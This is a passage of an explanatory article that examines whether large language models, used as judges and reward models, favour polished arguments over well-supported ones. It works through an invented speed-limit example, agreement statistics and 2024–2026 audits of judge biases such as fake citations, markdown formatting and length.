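# Do large language models favour fluent arguments over better-supported ones?

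## What it means to favour fluency over support

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict and produce language from very large collections of text. People now use them to grade essays, mathematical proofs and legal answers, and to score the output of other models during training. LLMs also write arguments that readers find persuasive. An argument can read well but give little reason to believe it, and in any of these uses, a system that learned from text might respond more to the prose than to the reasons. Researchers have been testing for this since at least 2023, with several kinds of experiment that measure rather different things.

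An invented case helps to fix the terms. A town council is deciding whether to lower the speed limit on residential streets from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour, and two residents write in. One letter is polished:

> Lowering the limit to 30 is the mark of a community that puts people first. Safe streets are the foundation of a thriving town, and speed is fundamentally incompatible with safety. The evidence-based path forward is clear: a calmer town is a safer town.

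The other is clumsy:

> I think 30 is better. on Mill Street they changed it two years ago and there was 14 crashes in the two years before, then 6 after. Church Street has about the same traffic and stayed at 50, it had 13 and then 12. so its not just crashes going down everywhere. Its only two streets I know.

The polished letter offers almost no support for its position. It calls that position evidence-based but cites no evidence, and its main premise, that speed and safety do not go together, more or less restates the conclusion. The clumsy letter gives crash counts from before and after the change on Mill Street and on a comparison street, Church Street. Crashes fell by eight on Mill Street and by one on Church Street, which makes it hard to attribute the whole drop to milder winters or safer cars. Forty-five crashes on two streets are not conclusive, but they give the council some evidence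 to consider.

Polish means surface features: grammar, flow, structure, a confident tone, technical vocabulary. An editor can change all of these and leave the support as it was. Correcting the clumsy letter's spelling would not alter a single crash count, and no amount of line editing would put counts into the polished one. Some researchers build a similar separation into their instructions to models. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), the prompt for rating fluency tells the model not to penalise false or unsupported claims. (Fluency there is narrower than polish, since tone and formality do not count towards it.)

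Much research on the other qualities of a good argument starts from a taxonomy in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which draws on theories of logic, rhetoric and debate going back to Aristotle. Its logical dimension is cogency. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and, together, sufficient to draw it. A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worth believing. Theorists use this standard instead of truth because it is often unclear whether an everyday premise is true. Premises can be sufficient without being conclusive, since new information can overturn most ordinary arguments. By this measure the clumsy letter does fairly well, but the polished letter is a thin argument because its premises are missing or too weak to support its conclusion.

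Effectiveness, the rhetorical dimension, is how well argumentation persuades its target audience. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and the arrangement of the parts all contribute to it, and much of polish falls under the last three. But effectiveness depends on the reader. The polished letter might persuade a public meeting, while a traffic engineer might think only the clumsy one deserves a reply.

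Reasonableness, the dialectical dimension, is how far an argument helps to settle the issue in a way its audience can accept. This includes rebutting foreseeable objections. The Church Street sentence answers one, that crashes may have been falling all over town. Neither letter deals with longer journey times.

In the taxonomy, cogency contributes to both effectiveness and reasonableness, since good evidence can help persuade, but the three qualities are still distinct. A judge that picks the polished letter may be right if the question was which letter would persuade more residents. The choice counts as favouring fluency over support only if the task was to assess support, and a request for the "stronger" argument doesn't specify that. This ambiguity predates language models. Wachsmuth and colleagues cite a 1969 work in which Perelman and a co-author asked whether a strong argument is one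 that persuades its audience or one that ought to.

### How a model judges a text

An LLM judge is a language model used to score a text or choose the better of two. The user puts the text and some criteria into a prompt, and the model writes a verdict, often after a short explanation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that gave the practice its name, describes three set-ups. The judge can give a single text a mark, say from 1 to 10. It can compare two texts and name the better one or declare a tie. In either case, it can also be given a reference answer, which is more suitable for mathematics than for local politics.

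Scoring each text separately takes little compute, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may change with a different judge model. Direct comparison is better at detecting small differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, and the judge may favour whichever text comes first. The cautious remedy for this order bias is to run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same text wins both times.

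The paper's prompt for comparing two answers, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and tells the judge to ignore length. The criteria don't include whether the reasons support the conclusion, though accuracy and relevance are closely related.

A reward model does a similar job but outputs only a number. To build one, engineers add a small output layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal representation of a text into that number. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a labeller chose one and rejected the other, until the chosen response tends to get the higher number. The number is then used as the reward for training a second model, which learns to produce what the labellers liked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)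 warns that preference labels are judgements and that a labeller may reward confidence when the answer is wrong.

Choices between pairs still have to become scores. The standard tool, for reward models and often for research on argument quality, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every text a positive strength. If text A has strength a and text B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

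Suppose 40 residents compare the two letters and 30 prefer the polished one. The model then gives the polished letter three times the strength of the clumsy one, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Suppose also that the clumsy letter beats a third letter two times in three. If the clumsy letter has strength 1, the third has strength 0.5, and the model predicts that the polished letter would beat it with probability 3 / (3 + 0.5), about 0.86, though nobody compared those two. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) use this method to rank arguments from LLM judges' choices, counting each tie as one win for each side.

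Reward models use the same formula on a logarithmic scale. If x and y are the natural logarithms of a and b, the probability that A wins becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

The odds that one text beats another depend only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring text wins about 73 per cent of the time. Because each text gets only one score, nobody can tell from it whether the text won for its evidence or for its prose.

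### Four letters instead of two

Finding out what a judge responds to requires two more letters: a well-written version of the clumsy one and a badly written version of the polished one. All four argue for the lower limit, so differences in their marks can't come from the prior-belief effect, a judge's tendency to rate an argument higher because it already accepts the conclusion. Suppose an LLM judge gives them these marks out of 10.

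| | Supported | Thin |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 6 | 5 |
| Rough | 4 | 2 |

Polish adds 2 points to the supported argument (6 against 4) and 3 points to the thin one (5 against 2), an average effect of 2.5. Support adds 1 point where the prose is polished (6 against 5) and 2 points where it is rough (4 against 2), an average effect of 1.5. This judge does respond to evidence, since it always scores the supported letter higher when two letters are equally well written. But it scores the polished thin letter above the rough supported one, by 5 to 4.

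The margin of 1 equals the polish effect minus the support effect, and this holds for any four marks. The marks are PS, PT, RS and RT, where P or R means polished or rough and S or T means supported or thin. The polish effect is the average of PS − RS and PT − RT. The support effect is the average of PS − PT and RS − RT. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels PS and RT and leaves PT − RS, which is the margin.

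Another judge might give PS 6, PT 4, RS 5 and RT 3. It also rewards polish, by 1 point, but its support effect is 2, and the rough supported letter now wins by 5 to 4. So a finding that a judge gives better prose higher marks does not yet show that it prefers thin arguments. That depends on the relative size of the two effects. (Nor does the table explain why polish pays. One suspect is low perplexity, meaning wording that the model can easily predict.)

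The sizes of the polish and support effects also depend on how much the experimenter changes. Correcting three commas will produce a small polish effect, while replacing the evidence from Mill Street with a controlled trial in fifty towns ought to produce a large support effect. There is no natural way to equate an amount of polish with an amount of support, so a result of this kind holds only for the amounts tested.

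Many experiments use only part of the table. A matched rewrite is a pair of versions of one text that differ in presentation but are meant to have the same content, like the pair marked in either column. Comparing the two versions measures the polish effect but doesn't show whether a better written letter would beat one with better evidence. A conflict pair sets a better written text against a sounder one, like the 5 against the 4, and shows which one wins but not why. The same margin of 1 could come from a judge that has a polish effect of 1 and ignores support, and that judge would need a different remedy.

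Researchers also cannot simply compare the marks given to well written and badly written arguments, because people who write with care often argue with care. In the corpus that Wachsmuth and colleagues annotated, cogency and effectiveness tended to rise together. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a method for finding out what reward models reward, uses a language model to rewrite each text in a way meant to change only one attribute. But the model tends to make other changes too, such as fixing typos when instructed to turn a negative review into a positive one. To correct for this, *RATE* has the model reverse the change in a second rewrite, then compares the two rewrites. Both lack the original typos, so the typos do not affect the comparison, provided the unintended changes are alike in both directions and affect the score in the same way.

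Polish is also hard to separate from content. Deleting the clumsy letter's last sentence, "Its only two streets I know", would make the letter sound more confident, but would also remove the writer's admission of how little data it rests on.

Before a conflict pair can be used to test a judge, someone must decide which text is worse. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, based this decision on whether a response follows its instruction. They wanted a criterion with an objective answer because a label in ordinary preference data may reflect only a rater's preference for longer text. In the adversarial part of their test set, one response follows the instruction, while the other departs from it but often has a more polished tone or a better format. They removed most pairs that a panel of ChatGPT judges got right, so error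 rates on the remaining pairs do not estimate how often a judge errs on everyday text.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the full table. It uses language models to produce right and wrong answers in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compares every right version with every wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per question. In three of the nine, the conflict pairs, the wrong answer has the more favourable style. However, the short versions are summaries, so they may leave out some of the reasons as well as changing the style. Neither test set measures cogency itself. It is easier to check whether a response followed an instruction or got a fact right than whether two streets are enough evidence for a conclusion.

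### Rating, changing answers and writing

The claim that models favour fluent arguments may mean that they rate such arguments highly, change their answers after reading them, or write them. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, since a model could well mark essays strictly but write poorly supported ones. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) separately tests how well models assess the quality of arguments, reason about them and generate them.

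For ratings, two groups of people matter. Ordinary readers like good prose as well, so their marks on the same texts show whether a judge's polish effect is unusual. Experts supply the standard of cogency. Researchers then report how closely the judge's verdicts match the human ones, and the simplest figure, the percentage of matching verdicts, flatters the judge when one verdict is common. If a teacher and a model each pass 80 per cent of essays at random, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, of them. Cohen's kappa takes this out:

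κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the teacher and the model actually agree on 74 per cent, kappa is 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Judging the Judges* (2024) recommends reporting a similar measure, Scott's π, alongside the raw percentage. When judges give scores rather than verdicts, many studies use Spearman's correlation, which compares how the judge and the human rank the texts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses it alongside kappa and accuracy.

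Even a high kappa can mislead. Take 100 pairs of arguments, presented in random order, and suppose that in 90 of them the better-written argument is also the better supported. A judge that always chose the better-written argument would agree with a perfect expert on those 90. Chance agreement is one half, so kappa would be 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Agreement could be higher still if the humans were ordinary readers who also preferred polished writing. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) warns that benchmarks relying only on human preference may conflate fluency with soundness.

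A test that measures whether models change their answers needs a different comparison. A model that abandons a correct answer after reading a fluent argument for a wrong one has failed, but changing an answer in response to an argument is often right, and people are swayed by fluent arguments too. An informative experiment gives people and models the same questions and texts, and counts how many changes in each group are towards the correct answer and how many are away from it. It also needs a less fluent version of each argument, to distinguish models that yield to fluency from models that yield to any disagreement.

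The baseline for a model's writing is human writing on the same question. A model's essay on speed limits may contain no crash counts, but many letters to a council contain none either. A writer who has never seen the crash records for Mill Street can only leave the figures out or make them up. The human writers therefore need the same sources as the model. They also need roughly the same length, since a longer essay has room for more reasons and more flourishes.

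## Agreement between model and human ratings of argument quality

Researchers had collected human ratings of thousands of arguments before LLMs could judge them, so an easy way to test an LLM judge is to have it rate the same arguments and compare the results. If models favour fluent arguments over well-supported ones, we might expect their ratings to match human ratings of rhetoric more closely than human ratings of logic. Much of the early work could not test this because it measured only which argument or speaker was more convincing. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), for instance, Rescala and colleagues gave models exchanges between debaters and asked who had won. Winning is evidence that a debater was effective, but a debater can win with poorly supported arguments.

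### Logic and rhetoric compared

Ocampo and colleagues ran a more direct test in May 2026, using 1,271 short arguments on 20 topics from an online debate portal. Crowdworkers had compared 13,952 pairs of these arguments and had chosen the better one, or declared a tie, separately for logic (cogency), rhetoric (effectiveness) and dialectic (reasonableness). The researchers put the same questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the models dated from 2024.

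The basic prompt asked which argument was "logically", "rhetorically" or "dialectically" stronger. A longer version explained what each dimension involves, such as whether the premises are sufficient. Another version added three example pairs from the same topic with the crowd's verdicts. Each model judged every pair three times, and the majority verdict counted.

Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, came closest to the crowd when it had the example pairs:

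| | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the crowdworker (per cent) | 53.0 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| Reported kappa | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.494 |
| Spearman correlation of the rankings | 0.479 | 0.488 | 0.464 |

The three columns are almost the same, and the other models showed no consistent difference between the dimensions either. On this evidence, model ratings agree with human ratings about as well on logic as on rhetoric, but not very closely on either.

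The reported kappas look better than they are. Kappa should be 0 for a judge that guesses, but the study reports 0.28 to 0.29 for random guessing and 0.41 to 0.44 for a judge that always answers "A". The ordinary formula gives a lower figure. For cogency, Llama chose A in 64.7 per cent of pairs, B in 31.4 per cent and a tie in 3.8 per cent, while the crowdworkers' shares were 44.6, 41.0 and 14.4 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore

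0.647 × 0.446 + 0.314 × 0.410 + 0.038 × 0.144 ≈ 0.42

and kappa is about (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or 0.19. The same calculation gives about 0.20 for effectiveness and 0.19 for reasonableness, so agreement is lower than reported but still level.

The rankings are a better guide. Each argument took part in about 22 comparisons, and some of the errors in single verdicts cancel out when the Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into scores. Random guessing produced a correlation near 0, and always answering "A" produced one between 0.10 and 0.15, well below Llama's roughly 0.48. The two measures can diverge widely. With the basic prompt, Mistral 22B answered "B" in about nine pairs out of ten, and its reported kappa was still 0.38, although its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the crowd's.

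A model could agree with human raters equally well on logic and rhetoric without distinguishing between them, because it could give the same answer to all three questions based on one overall impression of each pair. The prompts did not tell the models to disregard the other dimensions, and Ocampo and colleagues warn that a model might rate an argument's logic by its confident phrasing. Llama chose A in 64.7 per cent of pairs for cogency but in 52.2 per cent for effectiveness, so its answers to those two questions must have differed on at least one pair in eight. However, the example pairs also differed between dimensions and may have caused the shift.

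The same data could show more clearly whether the models separate logic from rhetoric. In some pairs, crowdworkers presumably preferred one argument for its logic and the other for its rhetoric. A model that forms only a single overall impression cannot match both preferences, so the test would measure agreement on these pairs alone. The results would be noisy, however, because only one crowdworker judged each pair on each dimension.

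The models also agreed with each other much more than with people. Rankings from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had a correlation of about 0.82 with Llama's, but neither model had an average correlation above 0.48 with the crowdworkers. Noise in the human verdicts must account for part of this gap. The rest could reflect skill that the crowdworkers lacked or preferences that the models share.

ArgBench, which Ajjour and colleagues published in April 2026, is broader. Its section on argument quality has 7,720 test items across nine tasks built from existing human labels. The tasks include choosing the better of two arguments, rating a single argument, and deciding whether a claim needs revision. Models are scored by macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 combines two rates: how often the model is right when it uses the label, and what share of the items that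 deserve the label it finds. Averaging over labels penalises a model that overuses one of them. If half of all pairs deserve "better" and half "worse", a model that always answers "better" is right half the time but has a macro F1 of 0.33.

Of the eleven models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best on argument quality, averaging 0.477 when given a few examples. It scored higher on the other skills measured in the same way, such as 0.664 for identifying an argument's perspective, though the comparison is rough because the number of possible labels varies between tasks. Larger models outperformed smaller ones by less on quality than on most other skills. In one task, which uses the corpus that Wachsmuth and colleagues annotated, models rate arguments as low, medium or high on a named dimension. GPT-4.1 scored 0.504 on this task without examples. That score pools the dimensions, so a model could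 reach it by rating rhetoric well and logic badly, or the reverse.

Many of the errors had little to do with the arguments, and a low score from a model that makes such errors is not a sign that it prefers good prose. Mistral 22B answered "better" in 89 per cent of 3,000 comparisons, and in 93 per cent when it had examples. In the two tasks that asked for ratings, it chose the middle label 83 per cent of the time without examples. When told to reason step by step, Qwen3 32B ran out of space before reaching an answer on 76 per cent of the quality items, and the researchers filled in a random label.

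ArgBench's reasoning tasks are closer to tests of cogency, because the answer depends less on taste. Given examples, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.908 at choosing which of two unstated assumptions links a reason to its claim. It scored only 0.514 at naming the fallacy in a sentence from a list of 13, and below 0.1 at locating and labelling fallacies in political debates, where models also often fail to identify the structure of the arguments. Not all of these mistakes happened because rhetoric misled the model. One test sentence blames "lousy people" for the thousands of pets left homeless and hungry, and its correct label is an appeal to emotion. Mistral 22B missed the emotional appeal and labelled the sentence a fallacy of relevance, explaining that it gave no evidence for the connection.

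### Similar rankings, harsher scores

Arguments of a few sentences leave little room for structure or style. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening debate speeches averaging 614 words. The speeches come from an evaluation of Project Debater, IBM's automated debating system. Expert human debaters delivered 152 of them, and automated systems produced the rest. Fifteen crowdworkers had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

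The 23 models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o3, all from the first half of 2025. Sternlicht and colleagues based the prompt on the crowdworkers' instructions, asking each model to imagine being in the audience while a speaker tried to persuade it. The score mixes argument strength with relevance and style, and the instructions make it closer to a measure of effectiveness than of cogency.

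To compare models with people, the researchers took pairs of crowdworkers who had rated the same speeches, replaced one of the two with a model, and calculated a version of kappa that treats a near miss as partial agreement. Some models, including Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with the remaining person more closely than people agreed with each other. A model can do this by consistently following popular taste, whether or not that taste is sound. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular of two speeches 75 per cent of the time. Two people then agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent, of pairs, while a model that always picks the more popular speech agrees with each of them on 75 per cent.

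The researchers also used Kendall's tau to compare each model's ranking of the speeches with the ranking by average human score. Larger models generally did better, though o3 lagged behind. The two measures sometimes gave conflicting results. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the speeches less well than its 70B version and so had a lower tau, but it had a higher kappa, probably because its scores were spread more like people's.

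The stronger models, by contrast, ranked speeches much as people did but gave them lower scores. The difference in scores was clearest for the automated speeches. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the expert debaters an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 speeches may flow better than speeches stitched together from human-written arguments, but offer weaker reasons. The gap between model and human scores was smaller on at least one set of stitched speeches.

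If that description of the speeches is right, Qwen scored fluent speeches with thin arguments lower than people did, the opposite of what we would expect if it were especially swayed by fluency. I would not rely heavily on this result, though, because nobody rated flow and argument separately. GPT-2's text also tends to wander and repeat itself over several hundred words, so Qwen may have given low scores for bad writing. The researchers offer two other explanations: stronger judges may exaggerate the difference between good and bad speeches, and averaging fifteen people's scores smooths out extremes.

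By contrast, when the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches on the same topics, all five judges they selected for this comparison rated them above the experts' speeches. Two of the judges were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, so a preference for text from their own model family cannot fully explain this. The GPT-4.1 speeches had paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the experts' speeches were transcripts of people talking. Llama's written explanations praised the GPT-4.1 speeches for coherence and clarity more than any other speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues suspect that style contributed to the high scores. They had no human ratings of the new speeches, so it is unknown whether people would also have preferred them.

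### The attributes behind a choice

None of these scores shows which features of a text a judge responded to. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to infer this from the pattern of each judge's choices in *JudgeProfile*. They gave 21 LLM judges, including recent ones such as Kimi K3, 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Most of the pairs are ordinary chatbot answers or summaries, not arguments about a disputed question, so the results apply to argument quality only indirectly.

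Each judge first picked the better response overall, then picked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, including persuasiveness, fluency and logical validity. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and kept an answer only if the judge picked the same response both times.

This produces two kinds of figure. An attribute judgement records which response the judge considers more fluent, say, without implying that more fluency is better. A weight estimates how much that judgement counts towards the overall choice. The researchers found the weights by logistic regression, which fits the formula

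P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Each d is 1 if the judge found more of the attribute in response A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no stable answer. Each w is the weight of one attribute, and b allows for a general lean towards A or B. If a judge's weight for fluency were 0.5, finding A more fluent would multiply its odds of preferring A by e^0.5, or about 1.65, compared with giving no stable answer on fluency, all else equal. The weights summarise the judge's behaviour and do not describe the computation inside the model.

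Even when two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute judgements that could be compared. Cao and colleagues conclude that judges mostly see the same qualities but weight them differently. The estimated weights support the claim that weighting differs. Each judge's weights were stable when estimated from different halves of its data, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only about 0.6. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

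The evidence for the first half is weaker. The 85.9 per cent covers only cases where both judges gave a stable answer, about 22 per cent of the attribute comparisons in question. When "no stable answer" was counted as a third possible answer, the pattern reversed, and judges agreed less about attributes (a kappa of 0.425) than about the overall winner (0.491). Agreement was also weaker on some questions of substance. Among judges that disagreed overall, it was 64.2 per cent on factual accuracy and 66.0 per cent on whether the final answer was correct, where chance would give 50 per cent.

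Comparing a judge's weight for fluency with its weight for logical validity may not show whether it favours style over substance, because the judge assesses both attributes itself. If smooth prose makes the judge more likely to rate the reasoning as valid, the effect of the prose appears under logical validity. The judge could then have a weight of zero for fluency and a large one for validity, and still be choosing the smoother text. Detecting that would take an independent verdict on validity, from an expert or a proof checker. The weights are also hard to estimate when two attributes nearly always favour the same response, because the regression has few cases that separate them.

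The researchers also fitted new weights to each dataset's labels without changing the attribute judgements. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. But the preferences reflected in the labels differ between datasets. For example, longer responses tended to win in Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K. Closer agreement with the labels therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a judge favours sound reasoning more.

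### How agreement can hide a shared bias

Human ratings of argument quality are an unreliable standard. Ocampo's crowd verdicts came from one worker per pair, so nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed. Cao and colleagues asked seven people about 21 pairs of responses on which the models had disagreed. These were unusually hard cases, and any two of the people chose the same winner only 57.6 per cent of the time. Noise in human ratings limits how often even a perfect judge could agree with them.

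A bias shared by people and models raises the agreement between their ratings. Cogency and effectiveness are linked in the ratings that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected. This may be because careful thinkers are also careful writers, or because good writing influenced how raters judged the logic. In either case, a model that scores only the quality of the writing can agree with human ratings of logic.

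Take 100 pairs of arguments. In 80 of them the better-written argument is also the better supported, and the other 20 are conflict pairs, where the better-written argument is less sound. People say which argument in each pair is logically stronger. They get the 80 easy pairs right, but in the conflict pairs good writing sometimes misleads them. One LLM judge always picks the better-written argument, and another always picks the better-supported one. Both judges therefore agree with people on the 80 easy pairs, and their totals depend on the other 20:

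| Conflict pairs in which people choose the better-written argument | Agreement of the polish-only judge | Agreement of the support-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 85 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 10 of 20 | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 15 of 20 | 95 per cent | 85 per cent |

In the middle row, the two judges have the same score although they disagree on every conflict pair. In the last row, the judge that ignores support scores higher than the one that always recognises it. Ratings of rhetoric may not reveal the difference between the judges either. If people also split 10 to 10 on the conflict pairs when asked which argument is more persuasive, both judges again score 90 per cent, and the polish-only judge appears to follow logic and rhetoric equally well.

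The same could happen when a model matches teachers' marks on essays. Collecting 10,000 more pairs of the same kind would make the percentages more precise but would not distinguish the two judges in the middle row. To distinguish them, we need to compare them on the conflict pairs alone, using a verdict on soundness that does not come from the same raters.

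## Tests that change the wording or set polish against correctness

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with human ratings by controlling the texts. One way is to rewrite an answer to be longer, better formatted or more authoritative without changing how correct it is, then count how often the judge changes its verdict. Another is to show the judge a conflict pair in which a checkable standard, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, determines which text is sounder. Nearly all of these tests use chatbot answers and worked solutions rather than arguments about disputed questions, so they measure correctness more directly than cogency.

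### Fake citations, formatting and broken reasoning

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) named three of the biases in this literature. A judge shows fallacy-oversight bias if it ignores errors in the reasoning, for instance because the final result is right. It shows authority bias if it trusts a claim because of a citation, regardless of the evidence, and beauty bias if it favours an answer for its attractive formatting.

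*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CALM, a framework that tests for twelve biases, including fallacy oversight and authority. Six LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, chose the better of two answers. They then judged the same pair twice more, once unchanged and once after an edit meant to trigger the bias. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the pair is unchanged.

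The fallacy test used 500 questions from mathematics and science problem sets. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each, both with the right result but one less clear. In a problem about the price of a pen, the less clear answer works out a magazine's price with "boom, you got the mag price" and calls the reader "dude". GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one answer's reasoning to make no sense but kept its conclusion. Robustness rates ranged from 91.7 per cent for ChatGPT to 98.5 per cent for Claude 3.5, with GPT-4o at 98.4 per cent.

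Whether a robustness rate of 98 per cent is good depends on which answer has the broken reasoning. The judge should keep its verdict if it is the worse answer but switch if it is the better one, in which case 98 per cent would mean that the judge almost never noticed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran the test in October using CALM's rewrites, with the broken reasoning in the better answer. GPT-4o switched in 97 per cent of cases. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 figure unless the earlier test broke the worse answer or counted correct reactions as robust. Either way, GPT-4o was not overlooking the fallacies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, switched in only 62 per cent of cases, and five LLM judges from 2026 did so in 89 to 97 per cent.

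These fallacies are easy to spot, however. The instructions for the rewrite called for reasoning "as convoluted and incorrect as possible", and the new solution to the pen problem divides a price by "the number of unicorn horns in a fairy's tale". A judge could reject that for its style alone. Most poorly supported arguments are far less absurd, so a judge that passes the test might still miss a premise that is plausible but too weak. Ye and colleagues also asked two models to identify which bias a judging prompt might trigger. GPT-4-Turbo recognised fallacy oversight in 52 per cent of cases and verbosity in 90 per cent, while Claude 3.5 recognised them in 46 and 100 per cent.

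To test for authority bias, Ye and colleagues added an invented book, web address or quotation to an answer. The share of verdicts that stayed the same fell to between 66.2 per cent (ChatGPT) and 86.5 per cent (Claude 3.5). But these pairs came from ordinary preference data, on which the judges were less consistent even when nothing changed. GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6 per cent of its verdicts when a fake citation was added and 85.6 per cent when nothing changed, so the citations may have had almost no net effect on it. The difference for ChatGPT was 24 percentage points.

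Newer judges penalise fake citations instead of rewarding them. In the October tests, the typical 2026 LLM judge chose the better answer in 67 per cent of the original pairs. That rose to 89 per cent when the worse answer had a fake citation and fell to 31 per cent when the better one did. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only judge that still rewarded citations. It is unclear whether the newer judges are making a mistake, since some of the citations deserve suspicion. One credits Nelson Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest. The judges might respond better to real references, but Lukassen and colleagues did not test any.

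CALM has no test for beauty bias, but *Judging the Judges*, published in April 2026, measured a similar bias. Five judges compared answers in plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. They could declare a tie, which was the expected verdict. The score is the share of pairs that markdown won minus the share that plain prose won. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.10 for GPT-4o.

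On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57 per cent of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it 53 per cent of the time, and the other four judges between 73 and 97 per cent. Two annotators are very few, but some of the judges differed from them by a wide margin, and this is one of the few places in these audits where anyone compared the judges' preferences with those of humans.

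### Four audits that disagree about length

Verbosity bias usually means a preference for longer answers that are no better. Four audits in 2026 gave different accounts of it. In March, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used a new benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, and found that even strong judges were susceptible to length bias, among others. In April, *Judging the Judges* found that the direction of the bias differed between model families. In June, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reported that it was tiny in all 21 judges they tested. In the October tests, all five of the 2026 LLM judges showed it.

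| Audit | Texts | What it measured | Length result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (March) | 291 human preference pairs, edited so that length favours the rejected answer | Correct verdicts that became wrong | 11 to 66 per cent for general-purpose judges |
| *Judging the Judges* (April) | 50 answers, each paired with a padded version | Wins for the longer version minus wins for the shorter | −0.12 to +0.44 |
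| Norman and colleagues (June) | 2,391 unedited pairs from MT-Bench | Correlation between difference in length and verdict | Below 0.011 |
| Lukassen and colleagues (October) | 500 pairs of correct answers, one of them padded | Changed verdicts, minus changes on a plain repeat | 0 to 3 per 100 with the worse answer padded, 10 to 19 with the better |

All five judges in the April audit were also in the June one, so differences between models cannot explain why the results conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 in April and 0.0025 in June, and Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 in April and 0.0011 in June.

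The two audits measured different things. Each pair in the April audit contained an answer and an expanded version, about 2.8 times as long, that was meant to add no new facts, so a judge that preferred the longer version was rewarding filler, or at least elaboration. The MT-Bench pairs are ordinary chatbot answers to the same question, and the longer one may actually be better or worse. A correlation near zero shows that length did not predict the verdict, but the judge was neutral about length only if length did not predict quality either.

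Suppose that in 100 pairs the longer answer is better in 40 and worse in 60. A perfect judge would choose the longer answer 40 times, so its verdicts would show a slight preference for brevity. A judge that also favoured padding might choose the longer answer 50 times. Its verdicts would not correlate with length, so by the June measure it would look less biased than the perfect judge. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that the problem is solved, since they used a single prompt and a single measure. They also switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, which may have changed the results.

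The April scores also have weaknesses. With 50 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 means the shorter version won six more times than the longer one, and GPT-4o's −0.04 means it won two more. Three of the four model families had only one judge each, which is weak evidence for a difference between families. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, so the two Gemini judges may have favoured their wording as well as their length. But this cannot fully explain the preference for longer versions, because Llama had the highest score.

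The same audit included 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40 per cent of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete version in at least 88 per cent of cases. This suggests that they could detect missing content, even if some also favoured padding.

### Rewarding padding and punishing it

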